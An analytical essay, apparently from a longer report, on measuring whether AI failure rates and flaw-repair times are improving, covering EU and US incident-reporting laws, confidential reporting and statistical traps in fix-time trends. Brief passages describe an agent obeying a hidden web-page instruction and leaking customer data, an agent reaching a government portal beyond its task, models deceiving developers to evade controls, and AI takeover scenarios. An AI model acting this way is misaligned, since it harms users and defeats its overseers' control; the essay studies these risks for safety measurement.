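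Published totals wouldn't expose anybody's conversations, although developers may regard them as commercial secrets. The random sample raises more serious privacy questions, but it can be small compared with the traffic. Showing that a failure rate has fallen from 0.4% to 0.2% takes about 11,700 conversations at each date. If OpenAI's 0.15% figure is right, ChatGPT has more than ten times that many users in such conversations every day. OpenAI can evidently take such measurements, since it published some in 2025. Publishing absolute percentages instead of charts and relative changes would also spare outsiders from reading numbers off a graph.

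Laws that require developers to report incidents don't fill this gap, because they cover only the most serious cases. The gap would remain for models with published weights even if every company cooperated, because copies run on their owners' computers, where no developer can count the conversations.

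## What mandatory incident reports can add

Reporting laws could reveal some of the cases that news-based databases miss. Under such a law, a developer may have to report a death to a regulator even if no journalist hears of it, and the report can include the model, the dates and the fix. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents specifically as of May 2026.

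### Who must report, and how soon

The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report incidents. One applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, education, policing or the courts, or AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The other applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk". A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so a failure like GPT-4o's sycophancy would come under the second duty, if either applied.

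The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider of a high-risk AI system at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That rule could preserve the failing version long enough to measure its failure rate before the repair.

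*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the act requires developers of the most capable models only to report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily and the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. According to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

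The American laws are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As signed, it gives developers 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit in the version the governor announced in December 2025.

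| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the report covers about a fix | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Corrective action, with no set date | Nothing required |
| EU, most capable models | The developer | Serious incident, including cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Measures taken or planned, and a final report after resolution | Nothing required |
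| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breach or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Nothing required | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | Nothing required | No individual reports |

The deadlines would have made a difference in one of the cases from 2026. OpenAI had documented its agent's access to the Medicare portal by 12 August but didn't email the Australian government until 10 September. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the access had counted as a serious breach, the Code's five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the email. The limit would have mattered less in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff received the alert on 19 July, so a report would have been due by 24 July,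 and OpenAI told the public before that deadline, on 21 July.

SB 53 might not have covered either case. As signed, it counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test and injured nobody, so whether the law covers it would probably depend on how a lawyer read those conditions.

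### What the 2026 amendments moved

The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI days before they were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original date for hiring and policing was 2 August 2026.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles, shows that the EU postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the chapter containing the reporting duty in Article 73. That duty has technically applied since August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. On a plain reading, no provider has anything to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

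In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a limited number of member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement. The Commission still had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025.

The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could fine these developers only from August 2026. A rise in reports between 2025 and 2027 could therefore come from the duty extending to older models and from developers taking it more seriously.

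One amendment should make the records more consistent. Orrick explains that when a company builds a system on its own model, the EU's AI Office now supervises that system and receives the company's serious-incident reports. For high-risk products of this kind, the company can report to one office instead of separate national authorities, which might interpret the rules differently.

None of these regimes had to publish a count by December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the authorities have received no reports or several dozen. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, and no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

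### Are the reports good enough to show a trend?

A series of reports can show a trend only if the definition of a reportable incident stays the same. The EU's definition leaves a lot to judgement. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's draft guidance asks companies to assess environmental harm by its duration, extent and reversibility, and by the condition of the environment beforehand. Two companies could easily reach different answers about the same harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

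The scope may also change. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk, and allow the Commission to limit duties that overlap with other laws. These changes came before the high-risk rules started, so they didn't damage an existing series of reports, but similar changes after 2028 would.

None of the four regimes requires a report to include exposure, so the reports alone can't give a failure rate.

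The Code comes closest to requiring a record of when a developer fixed a flaw, but the dates it requires aren't the ones needed to measure how long the fix took. In the earlier example of a model that gives out home addresses, the developer learned of the flaw on day 12, switched off the search tool on day 13 and released a retrained model on day 40. If a stranger used an address to harass somebody and this counted as a serious incident, the Code would require the incident's start and end dates and a description of what the developer did. It doesn't list the date when the developer learned of the incident as required, though the reporting deadline is counted from that date.

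The end date is ambiguous too. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risk. The developer could reasonably say it did this on day 13 or on day 40, making the time to resolve either one day or 28. The developer doesn't have to show that the failure rate fell below a limit. If the flaw came back on day 120, it would have to file a new report only if the relapse caused another serious incident.

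Counting the documents would also give the wrong number of incidents. A developer that takes 140 days to resolve an incident will file six documents: an initial report by day 15, updates on about days 43, 71, 99 and 127, and a final report. A faster repair would produce fewer. act legal suggests that the Commission's reporting template lacks a clear field for the stage of a report, which would make double counting more likely. The Code also lets developers combine similar incidents that happen close together into one report, which lowers the count. An analyst would need an identifier for each incident, like the one in the flaw record described earlier.

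Finally, there must be enough reports to detect a change in the incident rate. If a regulator receives 46 comparable reports in one year, and the true rate then halves while use stays the same, it should receive about 23 the next year. A standard test would detect that change about four times in five. If reports fell from ten to five, the test would detect the change only about one time in four. The American regimes will probably receive far fewer than 46 reports a year. Even a year with no reports is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year.

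### When a comparison between years becomes possible

The estimates below use the first two full years in which a regime's rules cover the same kinds of system. They assume that the authorities release usable figures. Only California's law already requires authorities to release any figures.

| Regime | Constant definition | Exposure | Date of fix | Public access | Enough cases | Earliest comparison |
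|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Uncertain | No | Partly | No | Perhaps, but few would involve chatbots | Early 2030 |
| EU, most capable models | Fairly good | No | Partly | No | Perhaps | Late 2028 for newer models, late 2029 for all |
| California, SB 53 | Good so far | No | No | Summary only | Very unlikely | 2028 |
| New York, RAISE | Too early to say | No | No | No | Very unlikely | 2029 |

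The reporting duty for the most capable models is the most promising. An analyst could compare reports for August 2026 to July 2027 with those for the following 12 months, using only models released since August 2025. Those models have the same duty in both years, and the Commission can impose fines throughout. Reports name the model, so it should be easy to pick out the relevant ones. Some developers will still be resolving cases from July 2028 that autumn, and will file their final reports later still.

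Older records may also help. The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years, so if the AI Office later chose a better format, it could ask developers to fill in missing dates, provided they had recorded them at the time.

### How a new duty or threshold breaks a series

American crash data show how much reporting rules can affect a count. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. By mid-May 2022 they had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. Nobody had collected these reports systematically before, so a chart that began in 2020 would show a surge that came from the new reporting rule. Tesla's share was large partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically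 and some competitors' cars didn't. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare makers, since it had no matching figures for the number of cars or the miles they drove.

A change in the threshold can have the opposite effect. In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order so that companies no longer had to report driverless-car crashes that caused only property damage under $1,000. Suppose a company had been reporting 100 crashes a year, 30 of them below that threshold. Its next annual total would be 70, even if the number and severity of its crashes had not changed.

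When a reporting threshold changes, a regulator can make counts from before and after the change easier to compare by applying both thresholds to the same cases for a year. If the new rule captures 70% of the cases captured by the old one, an analyst could multiply earlier totals by 0.7. This works only if the mix of minor and serious crashes was about the same in earlier years. Tracking a category that the change doesn't affect, such as deaths, is safer, but there are usually too few deaths to reveal a trend quickly.

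The EU's high-risk rules will also cause reports to rise, because they exempt systems already on the market when the rules began until the provider significantly changes the design. Suppose that companies use 1,000 hiring systems and that one in 20 has a serious incident each year. If the rules cover 200 of the systems in the first year, the authorities should expect ten reports. If redesigns and new products bring the number to 500 in the second year, they should expect 25, a rise of 150%, even though hiring systems are as dangerous as before. To correct for this, the authorities would need to publish how many systems the rules covered each year.

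The number of reports also depends on how hard developers look for incidents. The Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report problems. A developer that follows these requirements carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a rise in reports in the first year could mean that the law is working.

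### The case for confidential reports

Aviation also collects voluntary reports. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe near misses and mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly, which gives them a reason to report events that hurt nobody and that no inspector would have found.

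Staff at AI developers know about such events. Unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged that they had known about the hijacked German wiki for weeks before Reuters reported it. With a confidential channel to an outside body, one of them might have reported it sooner and in more detail. The Code asks developers for data on near misses, but only for patterns connected to a serious incident, so they don't have to report other near misses.

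Confidential reports can also contain evidence that a developer or user wouldn't publish. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack this material because it can be sensitive. For example, an agent's written reasoning may show whether it misunderstood a request or followed a hostile instruction, but it may also contain the user's private documents.

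Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups: how developers built the system, the conditions in which it was working, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and sends a customer's data to a stranger. The developer could train the agent to resist such instructions, and the company using it could block untrusted pages. Readers of a database that recorded only "data leak" would not learn that either fix was relevant. Aviation investigators use a similar scheme to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation's decisions.

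Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to send them. The number of reports will rise if a company encourages its engineers to report, which may be a good sign, and will fall if engineers come to fear for their jobs. NASA cautions that the voluntary reports it collects can't show how common a problem is in the whole aviation system.

Comparing shares instead of totals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose prompt injection accounts for 40 of 200 confidential reports in one year and 60 of 500 in the next. Its share has fallen from 20% to 12%, but that may only be because the scheme has become better known among people who deal with other failures. The number of reports about prompt injection has risen by half, but that may not show that prompt injection has become more common.

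The EU didn't design its mandatory reports to measure a trend either, so this objection isn't decisive. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives their main aims as early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability. Confidential reports would probably provide better early warning, since they would include near misses. Mandatory reports are better for accountability, because a developer that wants to hide a death wouldn't report it voluntarily.

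The two also need different incentives, so combining them in one scheme would be risky. An engineer who thinks a regulator might use a report to fine the company will write less or ask a lawyer first. According to act legal, filing an EU report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. If it doesn't, companies may classify borderline cases as less than serious, which would reduce the number of mandatory reports.

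Confidential reports can still help to measure failure rates indirectly because, like the public databases, they show testers which failures to write prompts for.

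## Checking whether an improving trend is real

Suppose a developer publishes a dated list of flaws in its models, and the average time to fix them has fallen from 110 days to 20. Its engineers may have become faster, but several other things can produce the same fall even if every repair takes as long as before. An analyst with the list can check for most of them, but needs to confirm that both averages measure the same thing before testing whether the fall is larger than chance. No developer has published such a list, so many of the examples below are invented.

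### Flaws that are still open

Suppose half of all flaws always take 20 days to fix and the other half always take 200. Of 100 flaws reported in January 2025, the developer has fixed all by the end of August, in 110 days on average. Another 100 flaws are reported on 1 September 2026, and an analyst calculates their average fix time on 4 December, 94 days later. By then the developer has fixed only the 50 quick flaws. The 50 slow ones have no fix time yet, so the analyst leaves them out and gets an average of 20 days. The developer appears to have become more than five times faster, but its speed hasn't changed.

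This is censoring, and neither obvious remedy works. Leaving out the open flaws gives 20 days. Counting them as fixed on the day of reading gives (20 + 94) / 2, or 57 days, still about half the true figure.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958, and medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the share of flaws still open at each age:

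S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over every age tᵢ up to t at which the developer fixed something

Here dᵢ is the number of flaws fixed at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still open and still being followed just before that age. A flaw that is unfixed when the analyst stops following it counts in nᵢ up to that age and is never counted in dᵢ.

For the September flaws, 100 were open just before day 20 and the developer fixed 50 that day, so the curve falls to 1 − 50/100, or 50%. It stays there until the data end on day 94. The curve for the January 2025 flaws also falls to 50% on day 20 and stays there until it falls to zero on day 200. The two curves are identical for the 94 days they share, so the apparent improvement is gone.

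The method can also combine flaws of different ages. Suppose the analyst adds 100 flaws reported on 24 November, none of them fixed yet. Nobody has followed these flaws for 20 days, so they don't count in n at that age. The curve still divides 100 fixes by 200 flaws and gives 50%. Dividing by all 300 flaws would make the developer look slower than it is.

A Kaplan–Meier curve can't show what happens after the data end. If the developer had cut its slow repairs from 200 days to 120, the improvement wouldn't appear in the data on the September flaws until 30 December. Analysts should therefore compare groups only at ages that both have reached. The curve also has a margin of error, which is about 10 percentage points either way for a share of 50% estimated from 100 flaws.

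Grouping flaws by the date they were fixed, instead of the date they were reported, avoids this kind of censoring but creates other problems. The Zero Day Initiative series in *SoK* evidently groups them this way, since its latest quarter covers only six weeks and yet has a median of 148 days. Suppose that half of flaws take 20 days to fix and half take 200, and that the number of reports doubles every 180 days. The slow flaws fixed today were reported 180 days before the quick ones, when there were half as many reports, so today's fixes include two quick ones for every slow one. Their average is (20 + 20 + 200) / 3, or 80 days instead of 110, only because reports grew. Growth that fast is plausible, since *SoK* found that the monthly number of CVE records nearly quadrupled between January and October 2026.

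### A change in the mix of flaws

Even a complete list of flaws can mislead if the kinds of flaws on it change. If easy flaws always take 10 days to fix and hard ones always take 100, the average time to fix falls as the share of easy flaws grows, even though neither kind is being fixed faster.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 50 | 55 days |
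| Second year | 90 | 10 | 19 days |

The average falls by almost two-thirds, but the developer didn't fix any flaw faster. A Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't correct this, because a larger share of the flaws did close within 10 days.

The solution is to calculate the time separately for each kind of flaw and combine the results using the same weights in both years. With half the weight on each kind, the average is 55 days in both years. *SoK* made a similar correction when it found that the share of software vulnerabilities rated high or critical had risen from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The organisations that publish the records had changed over that time, so the researchers recalculated the share with the mix of organisations held at its 2025 level and found that it still rose.

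The mix of AI flaws could easily shift in the same way. Developers now use models to search their own products for flaws, which may turn up many simple ones. Chrome fixes flaws faster when the report names an AI system as the finder, so its median fix time would fall as those reports became more common, even if its engineers worked at the same speed. The mix can also get harder to fix. Di Chiappari notes in *Rethinking MTTR* that Google has worked on handling incidents for years, yet its repair times are still not close to zero because new systems keep bringing new kinds of incident. A developer whose average repair time stays flat while its products become more complicated may be improving.

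Splitting flaws by severity is probably not enough. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), a talk based on a public database of software incidents, found essentially no correlation between an incident's severity and its duration across about 7,000 incidents. The cause seems to matter more. A student study of Google's public incident reports, from the CSE3000 Research Project, found that incidents involving incompatible software versions took 69.8 hours to resolve on average, compared with 26.7 hours for all incidents. These incidents were the least common type, so a few more or fewer of them in a year could noticeably change the average.

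The analyst should sort flaws by what was known when the developer detected them, such as the kind of failure and whether a recent update caused it. Sorting by the kind of fix can hide real progress. For example, a developer might learn to use a two-day filter for flaws that used to need a month of retraining. Users would be better off, but the repair times for filters and for retraining might both stay the same.

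Another way to hold the mix steady is to compare two methods during the same period. *DrP* (2025), which describes a Meta tool that automates part of outage investigations, compared incidents handled with and without the tool over the same months. It included only incidents serious enough to need a written review. Comparing the same months rules out seasonal effects and company-wide changes, but teams weren't assigned to use the tool at random. Those that used it may have had more familiar incidents, which are easier to automate and quicker to fix.

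### Whether chance could explain it

Davidovič tested how well average repair time detects a real improvement, using incident records from three companies. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the number of incidents each company had in 2019. In each run of the simulation, a computer drew two groups of incidents from the same company, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two averages. The groups had roughly 50 to 300 incidents each, which matches half of each company's total for 2019. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

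| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the average got worse | Runs in which it improved by 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

Every run included a real improvement, but at two of the companies the average still got worse in about 40% of runs. With no improvement, the average would have fallen in half of the runs by chance. At Company A, it fell in 62% of the runs with a real improvement. A manager there who saw the average fall should therefore raise the odds of a real improvement by a factor of only 0.62/0.50, or 1.24.

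Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the average got worse in about a third of the runs. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash reported that the only company whose results came close to the true 10% had thousands of incidents, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Steve McGhee says in the Google podcast episode *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* that people still make decisions based on the average.

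These simulations used service outages, which typically last minutes or hours, whereas flaws in language models can last for weeks. But flaws have the same mix of many short cases and a few very long ones, and a developer has fewer flaws to count. jabenninghoff found that with 100 incidents before and 100 after, a real improvement of 25% is statistically significant only 36% of the time. Detecting a 10% improvement requires 4,000 incidents before and 4,000 after, which would take one organisation about 80 years to collect, or one year if 80 organisations pooled their records. Only a handful of companies train leading models, so pooling wouldn't solve the problem.

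Suppose a developer fixes 40 flaws a year and the fix times vary as widely as the incidents in that simulation. With no real change, the geometric mean of its fix times, an average that gives less weight to extreme values, could still fall by 42% or rise by 73% from one year to the next. Only one year in twenty would produce a change outside that range. A 30% improvement would therefore be very weak evidence that the developer had become faster at fixing flaws.

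An analyst with a real list of flaws can test whether chance explains the difference between two years without assuming anything about how fix times vary. A computer pools the flaws from both years, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and records the difference between the groups in the share of flaws still open at a given age. Using this share means that flaws not yet fixed count too. The computer repeats the split several thousand times. If the random groups differ by at least as much as the real years in more than 5% of the splits, chance is a reasonable explanation.

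Brooker objects to trimmed averages, which drop the longest cases to reduce noise, because those cases dominate what customers experience. The geometric mean has a milder version of the same weakness. If a developer halved the time it took to fix its 39 ordinary flaws but left one other flaw open for two years, the geometric mean would still improve a great deal.

### Definitions, retired models and targets

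A developer can change its fix times, sometimes innocently, by changing what it counts. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* measures recovery from when customers were first affected or, if nobody entered that time, from when staff declared the incident. Suppose customers lose service at 9:00, staff declare an incident at 9:40, and they fix it at 10:10. The recovery time is 70 minutes if somebody entered the 9:00 start and 30 minutes if nobody did. GitLab acknowledges that staff fill in the original fields much less often than the final figures suggest. If they entered the start time more often, GitLab would appear to recover more slowly.

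The analyst should therefore check what share of flaws has each date recorded, and whether that share has changed. If the definition changed, the analyst needs a year of figures under both the old and new rules, as after a change in a reporting threshold, because a fall that appears only under the new rules is not an improvement.

Counting retired models as fixed can have a larger effect. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) shows a similar problem in 43 repair records for solar-power equipment. The recorded times averaged 216 days, but most were either 50 days or less or 300 days or more. The shorter times include units that technicians inspected and scrapped, so counting those as repairs would make the technicians seem faster at repairing equipment than they were.

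Suppose a developer fixes 50 of a model's 100 flaws in 20 days each, then retires the model when the other 50 have been open for 80 days. If it counts the retirement as a fix, its average fix time is 50 days. If the open flaws would have taken 200 days to fix, the true average is 110. Treating them as unfinished in a Kaplan–Meier curve is better, but this assumes that the developer would have fixed them about as fast as flaws in its other models. The assumption fails if the developer retires models partly because their flaws are hard to fix. That is another reason to keep these entries open until somebody has tested the successor.

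Splitting one flaw into several entries also shortens the average time to fix. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to fix a flaw but records it as five entries, and closes four of them in two days with small changes to the system prompt. The average falls from 60 days to less than 14. Closing an entry early has a similar effect.

People have more reason to do these things when they are rewarded for the number. de Vesine and Luck, who work at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that companies reward staff based on simple measures such as average recovery time, which creates perverse incentives when incidents are rare. Blameless adds that employees whose jobs or bonuses depend on the figure may misreport data or hesitate to raise a problem that would harm it. If so, a target for fixing flaws quickly would also reduce the number of flaws found. Blameless sells software for handling incidents,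 so it has an interest in the subject, but the mechanism is familiar from many other fields.

Even honest managers tend to work on the metric they can improve fastest. Antimetal, a software vendor, advises that teams can shorten repair time within weeks by changing procedures, while making failures rarer takes multiple quarters of engineering work. A developer that followed this advice would report faster fixes long before its models failed less often.

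Records can show whether a developer is closing flaws too early. If the developer has a 90-day target, the analyst can plot how many flaws it closes on each day and look for a cluster just before day 90. A cluster alone may only mean that people work harder near a deadline. But if flaws closed between days 80 and 90 come back more often than flaws closed earlier, the developer is probably closing them before the repair works.

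A developer that quietly accepts fewer reports is harder to catch, but a test from Mosk's study of Project Glasswing could be adapted. The study compares American firms with Chinese ones, so tighter Chinese disclosure rules could have distorted it. Such rules would have led Chinese firms to publish fewer of their own vulnerabilities, and independent bodies would have published a larger share. Instead, the firms published more, and the independent share did not change. An analyst could similarly track the share of known AI flaws that appear only in researchers' papers, news reports and public databases. If that share rises while the developer's own list shrinks, the developer has probably narrowed its definition.

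### Whether fixes survive the next model

Fix times can improve while the fixes get worse. Suppose a developer fixes 60 of its 100 flaws within 90 days in one year, and three of those 60 come back. The next year it fixes 75 of 100 within 90 days, and 25 of those 75 come back. The developer is faster, but the number of flaws with a working fix has fallen from 57 to 50.

Censoring also makes recent fixes look more durable, because their flaws have had less time to return. A flaw often returns when a developer releases a new model, as the goblins did with GPT-5.5. Suppose one fix in five fails this way, typically 150 days after the repair. On 4 December 2026, fixes completed that September would show no recurrences, while those from a year earlier would show 20%. The analyst should count only fixes that have been through the release of at least one successor model, or draw a second Kaplan–Meier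 curve of the time from fix to recurrence.

Waiting for users to complain about a new model would miss most recurrences of old flaws, so the developer or an outside tester has to look for them. For each closed flaw, they can test every new model on fresh prompts, using the same rule and judge as before, both with and without the product's filters and system prompt. If they tested only with the filters and system prompt, an instruction like the one against goblins would look like a repair to the model.

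Even a few dozen retests can be informative. If a tester rechecks 30 fixes in a successor model and finds that none has failed, the recurrence rate is probably below about 10%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for failure rates. But the 30 have to be a random sample of the closed flaws, or at least include the hard ones, because a developer would want to choose the flaws it repaired most thoroughly.

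Recurring flaws can also change old results. When a flaw returns, the developer should reopen its entry and restore the original detection date, which raises the share of flaws from that year that are still open. The curve for 2026 could therefore look worse in 2028 than it did in 2027. With each publication, the analyst should redraw the curves for earlier years and label every curve with the date the data was read.

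### Do independent sources agree?

All the checks so far use the developer's own list, so a false or incomplete list could pass them. Outside tests, incident databases and reports to regulators have different weaknesses. If they also show an improvement, a single error is less likely to explain the whole trend.

The sources have to be independent, however, and many that seem separate aren't. The 45 versions of Trout and colleagues' index all use the same nine series, and Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimates use OpenAI's failure rates for all the companies. Mosk notes that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar rise in severe vulnerabilities among 21 large technology firms after Project Glasswing began. If Epoch AI also counted CVE records, its finding confirms Mosk's arithmetic and choice of firms, but any error in the records would affect both results.

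Outsiders can measure a few fix times themselves. A researcher who finds a flaw can report it on a known date and then test the model every week against the same limit on the failure rate. This gives a time to fix that doesn't depend on when the developer opened or closed an entry. If the developer records a fix on day 28 and the researcher still sees the failure above the limit on day 60, the fix either doesn't work or hasn't reached the endpoint the researcher used. A dozen such cases a year would be too few to establish a trend, but enough to show whether the developer's dates were usually right.

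When the sources disagree, the pattern can suggest why.

| What the sources show | Likely explanations | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's fix times fall, but outside tests find the same failure rate | Entries closed without a working repair, or repairs that cover only the reported cases | Retest closed flaws with new prompts |
| Outside tests improve, but users see as many failures per conversation | The model recognises or has learned the tests, or people now use it for harder tasks | Judge a random sample of real conversations |
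| Recorded incidents per use fall, but outside tests don't improve | Journalists and users report a smaller share of failures | Compare with complaints made directly to the developer |
| Failures become rarer, but fix times don't fall | Fewer flaws, with harder ones making up more of the rest | Compare fix times within each kind of flaw |

A rise in a developer's average time to fix flaws may be a sign of improvement. If the developer prevented the easy flaws before release, only the hard ones would be left to fix, and those take longer.

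### What would count as a sustained improvement

An analyst should set the standard before seeing the figures. A reasonable one would have five conditions:

1. The share of flaws still open at 30, 90 and 180 days is lower in each of three successive half-year groups, with the mix of flaws held constant and each group followed for at least 180 days.
2. The difference between the first group and the last is larger than chance would plausibly produce.
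3. Fixes from the later groups fail no more often than earlier ones once two successor models have come out.
4. Severe failures per million uses have not risen.
5. A source that the developer doesn't control shows a lower failure rate on prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

Two groups are too few to show a real trend, since developers tend to start measuring after a bad period. The next period would probably be better even if nothing had changed, because a run of bad luck usually ends. Three groups help, but their order alone is weak evidence. Three unchanged groups would come out in falling order by chance one time in six.

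The fewer flaws there are in each group, the larger the improvement has to be to be convincing. With 100 flaws in each group, a fall from 40% to 25% in the share still open at 90 days would be barely convincing, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of about 2 to 28 percentage points. With 40 flaws in each group, the share would have to fall by more than half. A developer that began keeping complete records in January 2027 would finish its third group in June 2028 and could meet the first two conditions at the end of that year. The condition about successors might take longer, depending on how often the developer releases models.

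Flaws missing from a developer's list could erase an apparent improvement. In the example with 100 flaws, if unlisted flaws from the last period later came to light, all of them open for more than 90 days, it would take 25 to bring the share open that long back from 25% to 40%, since (25 + 25) / (100 + 25) is 40%. That is a lot for one developer to have missed, but just five would raise the share to about 29%, and chance could then explain the difference. OpenAI's review of its agents' test runs back to November 2025 could uncover such cases, so an analyst would want to see its results before trusting a trend for that period.

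Later follow-up could also reverse an apparent improvement in how fast flaws get fixed. The developer might have fixed more flaws in the first 90 days by neglecting the difficult ones, so that the new curve of unfixed flaws starts below the old one but is above it by 365 days. Or a third successor might bring back flaws that had stayed fixed through the first two. Either finding should rule out a lasting improvement in fixing speed, although models might still be failing less often.

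A single severe failure shouldn't automatically reverse a finding of improvement. If a developer averages two severe failures a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven, but six or more in only about one in sixty. Six in a year would be good evidence that the rate of severe failures had risen, if usage had stayed the same. If the developer changes its definitions without a year of overlap, or stops letting outsiders test its models, the evidence for a trend ends at that date, and the analyst should say so.

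## What each side of the retries dispute expects the trend to do

Even if a developer met all five conditions, it might still be unclear whether anybody could try again after a far worse failure. The people who disagree most about this could all expect ordinary failures to become rarer, so an improving trend does little to settle it.

### Many ordinary tries and one critical try

The pessimistic case comes mainly from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) and concerns alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He doesn't claim that the problem would defeat human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He points out that most neural networks used the sigmoid function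 for decades before researchers discovered and adopted the ReLU, a simpler function that often works better. Alignment may have simple solutions too, but he expects people to face that critical first try before they have found them.

A common reply is that people will build many AIs and learn from each. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky answers with the example of France in 1940. The French army could lose a battle and try again, but it had only one try at the war. It had used the lessons of the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. Germany attacked through a gap in the forts, the Ardennes forest, which French commanders thought would take an army at least three days to cross, and France fell. Yudkowsky also gives the gentler example of a new shoe company, which can redesign its shoe many times but usually gets only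 one chance to succeed as a business.

If he is right, repairing GPT-4o's sycophancy was like redesigning the shoe. A developer that makes such repairs faster has improved at a task it can repeat, but it may still get only one attempt at a different, more important task.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first moment when AI could kill or disempower everybody if it tried. One AI might be able to do this alone, or several might by coordinating or just by all seeking power at around the same time. From then on, people are safe only if AI doesn't choose to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever reaching that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. He expects groups of AIs to be harder to guard against, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others.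 Whether retries remain therefore depends partly on who holds power, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

A commenter under *Irretrievability* distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, people can launch another as long as there is time, but a failed superintelligence could stop people from building another. The distinction affects how much faster fixes help. If a deadline is 200 days away, cutting each attempt from 100 days to 20 would raise the number of attempts from two to ten. Working faster after a failed critical try would not help, although working faster beforehand still could.

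### How much ordinary failures teach

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier failures. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer, which lost contact in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapour leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. He thinks NASA's experience with earlier probes, ground tests and excellent understanding of the physics brought the mission close to success, but they weren't enough to prevent the failure.

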